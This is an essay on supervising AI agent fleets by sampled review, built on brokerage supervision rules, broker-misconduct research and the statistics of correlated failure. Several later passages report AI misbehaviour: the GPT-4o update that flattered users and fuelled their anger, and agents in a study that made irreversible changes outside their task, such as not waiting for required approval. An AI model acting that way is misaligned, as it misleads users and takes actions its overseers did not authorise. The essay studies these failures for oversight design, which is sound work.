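# Reviewing samples of AI agents' work: the limits set by correlated errors and volume

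## How does reviewing a sample supervise the work that nobody reads?

Sampled review is a way to supervise more work than anyone can read. A reviewer closely examines a sample of the work and draws conclusions about the rest. Auditors do this with invoices, and factories do it with light bulbs. American securities firms have for decades supervised their brokers partly by reading some of their messages and checking some of their trades. Organisations that run large numbers of AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks with little human approval along the way) now face the same problem on a larger scale, and sampling is an obvious thing to try. Brokerage is a useful starting point because the industry's regulator has written down what a reviewer must look at and what a reviewer may skip.

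### What a brokerage firm has to review

A broker trades stocks, bonds and other securities for customers, while a dealer trades them for its own account as a regular business. Many firms do both and are called broker-dealers. According to the *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, most brokers and dealers must register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory organisation. This is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for brokerage firms. Stockbrokers are legally "associated persons" of a firm, which must supervise their securities business whether they are employees or independent contractors.

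FINRA sets out the details of that duty in *3110. Supervision*. As amended in November 2020, the rule requires every firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. A firm can meet this standard without catching every violation, because the standard applies to the system's design. The firm must write down its procedures and assign each broker to a supervisor. Registered principals, managers who have qualified with FINRA to supervise, must review "all transactions" in the firm's securities business and leave written evidence that they did. They must also review letters, emails and internal messages, at least to identify complaints, customers' instructions and the subjects that other rules specify. Merely opening a communication "is not sufficient review." Except in very small firms and for the most senior executives,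 people may not supervise their own work.

The rule's supplementary material, a set of numbered notes that forms part of it, qualifies the words "all transactions", which alone would seem to rule out sampling. Under note .05, a firm "is not required to conduct detailed reviews of each transaction" if it has a reasonably designed risk-based system that lets it concentrate on the areas with "the greatest numbers and risks of violation". Note .06 takes a similar approach to messages outside the mandatory subjects. A firm that lets some correspondence go out unread must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that they follow the procedures.

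FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which introduced the present rule, uses "risk-based" to describe a method for identifying the areas of greatest risk and reviewing those first. Software may select what to review, but a principal must still review the software's settings and is responsible for any flaw in its criteria that keeps the system from being reasonably designed.

This arrangement came about because of volume. FINRA's predecessors once required firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence about soliciting or executing trades, but dropped the requirement in 1998 because email had made it unworkable. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) set out two alternatives. One is a lexicon, a confidential list of words and phrases that flags suspicious messages. The other is random review by a "reasonable percentage sampling technique". The notice sets no minimum percentage,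 though a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher one. FINRA advised firms to consider combining the two methods, since a broker can evade the lexicon by avoiding the trigger words or sending text as an image. Random review can still catch such messages, because their wording doesn't affect which ones are selected.

At present, a principal must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. These are written messages that reach more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), the regulator FINRA proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which of these messages need advance approval. Its reasons included "the potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications". Under such a rule, firms would probably do more of their checking after customers had seen the messages.

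### The arithmetic of a random sample

In statistics, the population is everything the firm wants to know about, such as all the messages its brokers sent last year. The sampling frame is the list from which the reviewer draws the sample. Anything missing from the frame can never be drawn, however large the sample. If a broker writes to a client from a private email account, that message is in the population but not in the frame. This is one reason FINRA told firms to forbid business messages on personal devices that they could not supervise.

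A simple random sample of *n* records is a draw in which every possible set of *n* records on the frame has the same chance of selection. If the reviewer finds that a share *p* of the sample is bad, then *p* is also the natural estimate for the whole frame. Its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically stray from the truth when one repeats the draw, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

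A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. Across many samples, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose the brokers sent 1,000,000 messages, and a reviewer reads 1,000 of them and finds 10 bad. The estimated rate is 1%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 1.6%, or 4,000 to 16,000 bad messages in the million. The formula is a little rough with only ten bad messages, and an exact calculation gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Both intervals assume that the reviewer recognises a bad message on reading it.

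Reading one message in a thousand can be enough to support a conclusion, because the size of the population barely affects the standard error. For a sample of *n* records from a population of *N*, the full formula multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), which is practically 1 unless the reviewer reads a large share of the records. The table gives the results when 1% of messages are bad.

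| Messages sent | Messages read | Margin of error (points) | Bad messages sent | Bad messages the reviewer sees, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.62 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.31 | 10,000 | 40 |

The reviewer must read four times as many messages to halve the margin. The 2007 guidance is framed in percentages, which are therefore an awkward way to set the sample size for this purpose. A small firm that reads 1% of 10,000 messages reads 100 of them. Its margin is nearly 2 points on a rate of 1%, so it learns almost nothing about the rate. A large firm that reads 1% of a million messages has a margin of 0.2 points.

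### Four jobs for one sample

A firm may use a sample to estimate a rate, find violations, stop harm in time or deter people from misconduct. A sample can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

The share of messages read matters a great deal for finding violations. The reviewer in the example has measured the violation rate fairly well but has caught only 10 of the roughly 10,000 bad messages. To catch more without reading more, a firm has to read where violations are common, which is the argument for risk-based selection.

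FINRA's files give an idea of how much risk-based selection helps. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use, and about 10% broke the standards. Among 1,295 filings from firms in their first year, 889 (69%) did. A reviewer who wants to catch violations should therefore start with the new firms, but would greatly overestimate the overall rate by looking only there. Even the 10% rate covers only communications that firms filed, and is weak evidence about those they never had to file. Risk-based selection can therefore be excellent for finding violations without providing, by itself, a reliable estimate for the work outside the selection.

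Whether review prevents harm depends mostly on how soon it happens. In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023, so a misleading advertisement could circulate for three weeks before the regulator objected. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how many such advertisements there were, but it would not help customers who had already acted on one. Under the 2007 guidance, firms setting deadlines for reviewers should therefore consider how quickly a review loses its usefulness in their line of business.

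Reviewing a sample can change the messages that nobody reads through deterrence. A broker who knows that someone will read some messages, but cannot tell which, has a reason to behave in all of them. If a reviewer reads 1,000 messages out of a million, any one bad message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a broker who sends 1,000 bad messages has about a 63% chance that the reviewer reads at least one. Deterrence works only if the broker knows about the reviews, cares about the penalty and cannot predict the selection. FINRA's guidance touches on all three conditions. It advised firms to spell out the consequences of breaking the rules and to keep the lexicon secret, and under the 2014 notice FINRA lets firms keep the settings of their review systems visible only to supervisors.

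### From brokers to agents

*GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from the regulator FINRA, describes AI agents as systems that autonomously perform tasks on behalf of a user, planning, deciding and acting without predefined rules. They act through software tools, with little or no approval of individual steps. An agent in a brokerage might read a customer's request, look up the account, draft a reply and send it. A model, which is a trained program, chooses each action, and many agents can run the same model at once. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed the kinds of agents that firms had begun to explore, including ones that talk to customers, write software, watch for market manipulation and execute trades.

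Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported that 25% of FINRA's member firms say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers every use of the technology, so it doesn't show how many firms run agents. The share that do is probably much smaller, since the most common use in the earlier report was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

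A fleet is a large number of agents that one organisation runs at once, often as copies of one model. Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the agent's actions, their results and, where the organisation keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. A week's transcripts are the population, the organisation's log is the sampling frame, and 1,000 transcripts drawn at random give the same margin of error as 1,000 emails. This requires the organisation to keep a log. FINRA suggested that firms keep records of prompts and outputs, note which model version they used and when, and consider how to track what agents do. The newest report, as Almazora described it, adds detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

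Independence may not carry over. Two cases are independent when learning how one turned out does not change the odds for the other. If you asked 100 people on one street whether their electricity failed last night, nearly all would give the same answer, and after the first two or three, the rest would add almost nothing about the city as a whole. If you asked them whether they were born on a Tuesday, each answer would be new information. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two cases from one group are than two cases from different groups, with 0 for no more alike and 1 for identical. Within a street, ρ is close to 1 for the power cut and 0 for the Tuesday birthdays.

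The standard error above holds even when violations cluster, as long as the reviewer draws single messages at random and asks only about messages that brokers have already sent, because the randomness comes from the draw. It no longer holds when the reviewer takes whole groups at a time, such as everything one broker wrote, or when the firm uses last month's rate to predict next month's. Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision with a factor called the design effect.

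Brokers may well pick up bad habits from their colleagues, but they still make their own decisions. Agents in a fleet may all run on one model, and then every copy has the same fault if the model has one. The concern also extends beyond supervision of one firm. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that institutions relying on the same model vendors, cloud providers or data pipelines could suffer correlated disruptions across the financial system.

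Agents also act faster than people review. A review delay of days may be tolerable when a broker writes a few dozen emails in that time, but much less so when an agent can finish thousands of actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current regulatory oversight as mainly retrospective and argues that autonomous systems must be observable while they operate. Human reviewers would need real-time access to logs, which the paper considers feasible only with automation.

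A commentary in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights argued that Rule 3110 assumes a volume of work that compliance teams can manage with structured sampling and periodic review, and that AI breaks this assumption. This is right about finding violations but mostly wrong about estimating their rate, as the table shows. A reviewer who reads 1,000 transcripts out of 100 million learns the failure rate about as precisely as if the total were smaller. But if 1% of the transcripts contain a failure, the reviewer leaves about 999,990 failures unread.

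## Are violations by brokers independent of one another?

Economists have studied the disciplinary records of American brokers and found that brokers' violations are only roughly independent of one another. Sampling looks safer for brokers than for AI agents partly because brokers are separate people, who might be expected to commit violations independently.

### Repeat offenders and the firms that employ them

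Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, assembled the records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. They call these people financial advisers, but the group includes every broker, and about half of its active members are also investment advisers. FINRA makes them disclose 23 categories of events, including complaints, regulatory actions, criminal cases and bankruptcies. Egan and colleagues counted only six of these categories as misconduct, including final regulatory actions and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, and left out complaints that had failed or were still pending.

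By this measure, 7.28% of brokers had a record of misconduct, and about 0.60% had a new offence recorded in a given year. The median settlement was $40,000, so most of the offences were not clerical errors.

Brokers who offend once are much more likely to offend again. Among currently registered brokers with a record, 27% had two or more misconduct disclosures. Egan and colleagues could follow an offender for an average of 3.6 years after the first offence. If offences were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.60% a year, the chance of another in that time would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6, or about 2%. Single scandals that generate disclosures in more than one year could explain some of the gap, but the extra risk lasts too long for them to explain all of it. In the year after an offence, 11% of offenders had another. About 4% still did in the fifth year, and 1.5% in the ninth.

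Medical malpractice has a similar annual rate, roughly 1%, but it eventually involves more than half of American doctors, while misconduct involves only about 8% of brokers. Malpractice incidents are therefore much closer to being independent of one another.

A broker's violations are correlated with the same broker's later ones, and differences between firms show that violations by different brokers at the same firm are correlated too. If every broker independently had a 7.28% chance of having a record, the share with one at a firm of 1,000 brokers would usually be between 5.7% and 8.9%. At Oppenheimer & Co., which had more than 1,000 brokers, the share in 2015 was almost 20%. (The firm responded that it had invested in compliance and changed its senior leadership.) At USAA Financial Advisors it was about 2.8%. These differences also persist. When the share of a firm's brokers with new offences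 was one percentage point higher in one year, it was on average 0.33 points higher in the next.

Hiring partly explains why offenders are concentrated in certain firms. Nearly half of brokers who committed misconduct left their firm in the following year, compared with 19% of other brokers. Of the offenders who left, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, and they tended to join firms that already employed more offenders.

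Honest brokers move in the opposite direction. Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, studied American advisers from 2004 to 2019. Among advisers with clean records, the share leaving their firm in a year rose from 15.3% to 17.8% after misconduct at the firm, while advisers with a record barely reacted. The honest advisers who left went to firms with less misconduct, which Gelman and Shoham attribute to concern for their reputations. A firm can therefore end up with a high concentration of offenders even if nobody there corrupts anybody else.

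### Do brokers pick up misconduct from coworkers?

Influence between coworkers is hard to tell apart from sorting, or from the effect of a shared manager or pay scheme. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) distinguished them by studying mergers, which give brokers new coworkers they did not choose.

Suppose one firm buys another, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. Only the purchased firm's Atlanta brokers have a history of misconduct. The merged firm combines the two branches in each city, so the buyer's Atlanta brokers now work beside people with a history of misconduct and its Boston brokers do not. If misconduct spreads through contact, the buyer's Atlanta brokers should offend more than its Boston brokers in the following years.

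Comparing branches of one firm controls for anything that affects the whole firm. A badly run company may be more likely to seek a merger, for example, and the merger may put everyone under pressure, but the buyer's Atlanta and Boston brokers share those conditions. Dimmock and colleagues did this statistically by giving each firm in each merger its own baseline. They also measured the new coworkers' misconduct before the merger and the broker's own misconduct after it, to separate cause from effect.

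Dimmock, Gerken and Graham found that a broker was 37% more likely to commit misconduct after a merger if the new coworkers had a history of it. An earlier draft of their paper (2015), which puts the effect at 38%, gives more detail on the 483 mergers they studied, from 1999 to 2011. Among brokers with clean records from branches with a below-average rate of offending, 1.51% offended in the three years after the merger if their new coworkers also had a low rate, and 2.42% did if their new coworkers had a high one. The second figure is about 60% higher than the first, which is more than the 38% estimate, but this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between firms.

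The main objection is that branches of one firm can differ too. The draft deals with several versions of it:

- Dimmock and colleagues reassigned brokers to branches at random 5,000 times. The largest effect this produced was less than half the real one.
- Removing sales supervisors from the data barely changed the estimate, so dishonest bosses are unlikely to explain it.
- The effect remained when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county.
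- Brokers from the buying firm reacted about as strongly as those from the purchased firm. If weak controls at the buyer's branches were the cause, the purchased firm's brokers should have reacted more, since they usually did the moving.

I think differences in detection may explain part of the result. The study counts customer complaints that survived arbitration or ended without being withdrawn. A branch with a bad history may attract closer attention, so clients of the brokers who join it might be quicker to complain. The merger comparison can't fully rule this out.

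Similarity seems to strengthen the effect. In the draft, new coworkers who had offended raised a broker's odds of offending by about 52% if at least one of them was within five years of the broker's age, and by 28% otherwise. The increase was 51% if at least one was of the broker's ethnicity, and 21% otherwise. These differences were significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is weaker than for the main result, though Dimmock and colleagues kept the conclusion in the published article. Gerken told the University of Kentucky, his employer, that they used shared ethnicity as a proxy for the strength of a relationship and still found significant effects between coworkers of different ethnicities.

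### What clustering does to a sample of branches

When estimating a rate, it doesn't matter why coworkers resemble one another, because the intraclass correlation, ρ, includes the effects of influence, sorting and shared management.

The draft's figures allow a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between coworkers. In the three years before a merger, 1.14% of brokers offended. The rate was 2.04% among those with at least one offending coworker and 0.71% among those with none. If ρ were 0.02, a known offender's coworker would have a 1.14% + 0.02 × 98.86% chance of having offended, or about 3.1%. The observed 2.04% implies a ρ nearer 0.01. That is probably a little low, because one offender somewhere in a large branch is weak evidence about any particular coworker. So 0.02 is a reasonable, perhaps slightly pessimistic, assumption.

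Now suppose that a reviewer picks 50 branches at random and examines all 20 brokers in each, 1,000 people in total. Each broker has 19 coworkers whose results partly repeat the same information, so the design effect is

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.38.

The variance of the estimate is 1.38 times what it would be for independent cases. If 2% of brokers have broken the rule, the margin of error rises from 0.87 to 1.02 percentage points. The 1,000 brokers give about as much precision as 725 independent ones, and the reviewer would need 69 branches instead of 50 to make up the difference. The sample is still useful. If ρ were 1, brokers in the same branch would either all have broken the rule or all have followed it, and the sample would give only as much precision as 50 independent brokers.

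Clustering helps a reviewer find violations. After catching one offender, the reviewer should look next at that broker's other work and then at the broker's coworkers. FINRA applies a version of this idea by imposing extra requirements on firms that hire many people from firms it has disciplined.

### The messages on private phones

A small minority of brokers commit the misconduct discussed so far. Violations involving business messages on private phones are harder to treat as independent, because large numbers of people at many firms broke the same rule.

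Brokerage firms must preserve their business communications. In *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the SEC announced that the bank's securities arm had admitted failing to do so. From at least January 2018 to November 2020, its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of those records. The practice was firm-wide and nobody hid it, and managing directors and other senior supervisors did it too.

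In September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced charges against 16 more firms, which agreed to pay over $1.1 billion in total. It found the same failings at all 16, again including among supervisors. The following August, the SEC (2023) announced charges against another 11 firms, which agreed to pay $289 million in total. These announcements cover only firms that the SEC charged, so they don't give a rate for the industry, but they show that the practice was much too common to be the work of a few rogue brokers.

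The SEC's order *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC* (2022) shows why ordinary review did not help. Goldman monitored messages on approved channels and made them subject to review, but did neither for messages on unapproved apps, so those messages were outside the sampling frame. Goldman also had employees certify their compliance each year, which did not reveal the problem either.

SEC staff found the use of unapproved channels by sampling people instead of archived messages. They asked for data from the personal devices of about 30 senior employees, and all of them had used unapproved channels for business. The order doesn't describe a random draw, but if the 30 had been a simple random sample, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that more than 90% of senior staff had done the same. When nearly everyone breaks a rule, a reviewer needs to examine only a few people to discover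 it, provided that the records examined include the evidence.

The violations probably had shared causes. Texting was convenient, clients and colleagues did it, and a junior banker whose boss used WhatsApp had little reason to take the ban seriously. Texting may also have seemed harmless. In *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which the CLS Blue Sky Blog republished, the SEC's present leadership criticised its predecessors' 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for record-keeping violations of this kind, saying the cases had identified no direct harm to investors. Nicodemus (2026) reported that the SEC's Mark Uyeda had told investment advisers that stand-alone cases of this kind were no longer a priority. Brokers may adopt a convenient habit far more readily than join a fraud, so I wouldn't use the texting cases to estimate how strongly fraud clusters.

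### How far the premise holds

Brokers' violations are far from independent over several years, but much closer to it over an hour or a day. The texting went on for nearly four years at the 16 firms, and each employee sent their own messages. Egan and colleagues counted misconduct by 0.60% of brokers a year. Among some 650,000 registered brokers, that is about 3,900 a year, or roughly 16 per working day across the country. Working alongside offenders also doesn't lead most brokers to offend. Even in the merged branches where the newcomers had a high rate of past offences, more than 97% of brokers with clean records did not offend in the next three years.

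No single fault makes every broker at a firm commit the same violation in the same hour. The closest thing is probably a bad instruction from head office, such as an order to push an unsuitable product. Hundreds of brokers might follow it in the same week, but each would still have to read it, decide to go along with it and call clients one at a time, and some would refuse or complain.

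## How strongly do agents that share a model fail together?

A single fault can make a fleet of AI agents fail within the same hour, which hardly ever happens to brokers. But copies of one model don't always fail together. When researchers give one agent the same task repeatedly, it often fails on some runs and succeeds on others. The intraclass correlation between copies, ρ, is therefore usually well below 1 for ordinary mistakes, though a bad update or a wrong instruction can make it much higher.

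### How one fault reaches many agents

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they also have the same faults, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of invoice.

Agents in a fleet usually share more than their weights. Their operator may write one set of instructions for all of them and connect them to the same tools and reference documents. If a tool's description gives the wrong currency, every agent that uses the tool may get its sums wrong, even if the model is faultless. An update to any of these shared parts can also change the whole fleet at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends that organisations keep an inventory of the shared parts, track their versions and have someone independent review them.

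Similar agents can also respond in the same way when they receive the same unusual input at the same time, such as a corrupted price feed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists this risk alongside the spread of errors through a network.

Errors spread when agents send each other messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent passes on a wrong result and the next accepts it as valid. If both run on the same model, the second agent is less likely to notice the error, because it has the same blind spots. This is the closest parallel to the spread of misconduct that Dimmock, Gerken and Graham found among brokers, though agents can exchange messages far faster than coworkers pick up habits.

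### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

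The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

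OpenAI had tried the update on a small sample of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A larger sample of users would probably not have helped, because people often like being flattered and OpenAI was measuring what they liked.

The episode gives no value for ρ, because ChatGPT was mostly holding conversations, not acting as an agent, and OpenAI's accounts don't say how many conversations the fault affected. But it shows that an update can spread a fault to a very large number of conversations in about a day, and that the company responsible may need several more days to notice and remove it.

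### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies have different weights, but they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

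On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong answers to each question would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, against 12.7% for random guesses.

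Random guessing is a low bar, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. The differences between pairs are more informative:

- On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same basic architecture matched 7.6 points more often.
- More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, the regression of Kim and colleagues implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 13.5 points more often than two average models.
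- One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. It is

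(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose that each question has four options and that each of two models gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a model that slightly prefers one answer counts as nearly undecided.

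Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it.

Both studies compare different models, not copies of one model. They are relevant to an organisation that hopes to reduce shared failures by mixing models, but they don't show how often copies fail together. They also don't measure ρ. The 60% figure, for example, covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both get a question wrong.

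*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how strongly models' errors correlate when they forecast the answers to a set of questions. Across four families of models, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The design effect from the example of the brokerage branches makes ten copies of one model equivalent to about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models equivalent to about 2.2.

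### Copies of one model on the same task

Copies with the same weights can behave differently, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), repeated runs of an agent tended to use the same tools in the same order but enter different values into them. Two copies might both find an email, look up the sender and schedule a meeting, but choose different times. If only one time is acceptable, one copy fails and the other succeeds.

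For copies working on the same task, ρ depends on how much failure rates vary between tasks. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average failure rate, *p*, is 10%. If two copies get the same randomly chosen task and the first fails, the task must come from the difficult half, so the second copy's chance of failing is 20% instead of 10%.

The general formula is

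ρ = (variance of the tasks' failure rates)/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Here every task's rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and ρ = 0.01/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. Other sets of rates with the same average give very different values of ρ.

| How a 10% failure rate arises | Chance that a second copy fails if the first did | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 10% of the time | 10% | 0 |
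| Half of the tasks fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 20% | 0.11 |
| A fifth of the tasks fail 50% of the time, the rest never | 50% | 0.44 |
| A tenth of the tasks always fail, the rest never | 100% | 1 |

Failures by copies of a model are perfectly correlated only if every task either always fails or never does. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested whether this is true of the damage agents do. Nine models carried out 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems, in 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh copy of the company's database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task.

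No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop until an advisory board approved a change to the company's systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the task correctly in the other 27.

Khurdi reports an intraclass correlation of 0.21 across 100 combinations of a model and a task, and 0.12 in the set of models used to develop the test. These figures include differences between models as well as between tasks, so they don't exactly measure ρ for copies of one model. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 allow a more direct estimate. The model did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, at a rate of 5/32, or about 16%. If its true rate on the other 19 was zero, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.15. This estimate is rough because Khurdi's 95% interval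 for the 16% rate runs from 5% to 33%, which would put ρ anywhere between 0.05 and 0.32.

Khurdi designed tasks on which agents would fail some of the time, so real work may contain more tasks on which they always fail. In the main test, only five combinations of model and task produced any damage. None of the five failed every time, but with so few cases, the true share of damaging combinations that always fail could be as high as 45%.

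Correlations tend to be higher when agents answer questions. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports correlations on GAIA, a test of agents, that range from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model. On FRAMES, which tests reasoning and fact retrieval, they range from 0.50 to 0.71. One likely reason is that a model that doesn't know something won't know it on any run, whereas an agent may overstep its authority because of a small choice that it makes on one run but not another. However, the studies used different models and scored different things, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

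All of these values are for copies working on the same task. If two copies work on unrelated tasks, the difficulty of one task is no reason to expect failure on the other. Repeated runs also leave out the events most likely to disable a whole fleet. Khurdi's agents, for example, could not pass errors to one another and were not updated between runs.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* claims that agents on a shared model have a failure correlation "near one", and concludes that an organisation should add up its agents' risks as if all the losses would happen at once. That correlation is much too high for everyday mistakes, but it is easier to defend as a cautious assumption about what happens when a shared part breaks.

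### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Software engineers studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. To make a critical system more reliable, an organisation can ask several teams to write the same program separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at the same time.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests.

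If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, nearly ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

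The experiment used short programs for a single application, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. But it showed that programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how this can happen even if nobody copies anybody. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

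(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value we would expect if the programs failed independently. They therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because they are always tossed under the same condition.

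The formula for ρ in the previous section uses the same idea, but replaces the share of programmers who fail on an input with the share of a model's runs that fail on a task. A low failure rate doesn't remove the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of programmers fail on any one input. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, the vote cuts it by a factor of only about 100.

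Some inputs seem to be hard for nearly every AI model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 on one test, that all 37 models it studied got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, even one such question would be unlikely, even with every model wrong 70% of the time. A few of the 160 may have had a wrong answer key, which would also be a shared cause of the errors.

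### The common-cause model

A bad update can make agents fail on easy tasks as well as hard ones. Reliability engineers have a simple model for such faults, which they developed for equipment such as the backup pumps and generators in nuclear power stations. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to an AI agent and an AI auditor that may overlook the same fault, but the model works equally well for a fleet of agents.

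Suppose that in any given hour there is a probability γ of a shared fault that makes every agent fail. Otherwise, each agent fails independently with probability *q*. An agent's overall chance of failing in that hour is

*p* = γ + (1 − γ)*q*,

and the correlation between two agents is

ρ = γ(1 − *q*)/*p*.

The ratio β = γ/*p*, known as the beta factor, is the share of an agent's failures that come from the common cause.

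If γ and *q* are both 1%, then *p* is 1.99%, and ρ and β are both about 0.5. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, about 10 fail in a typical hour, but all 1,000 fail in one hour out of 100. If the agents failed independently at the same overall rate, about 20 would fail each hour, and almost never more than 40.

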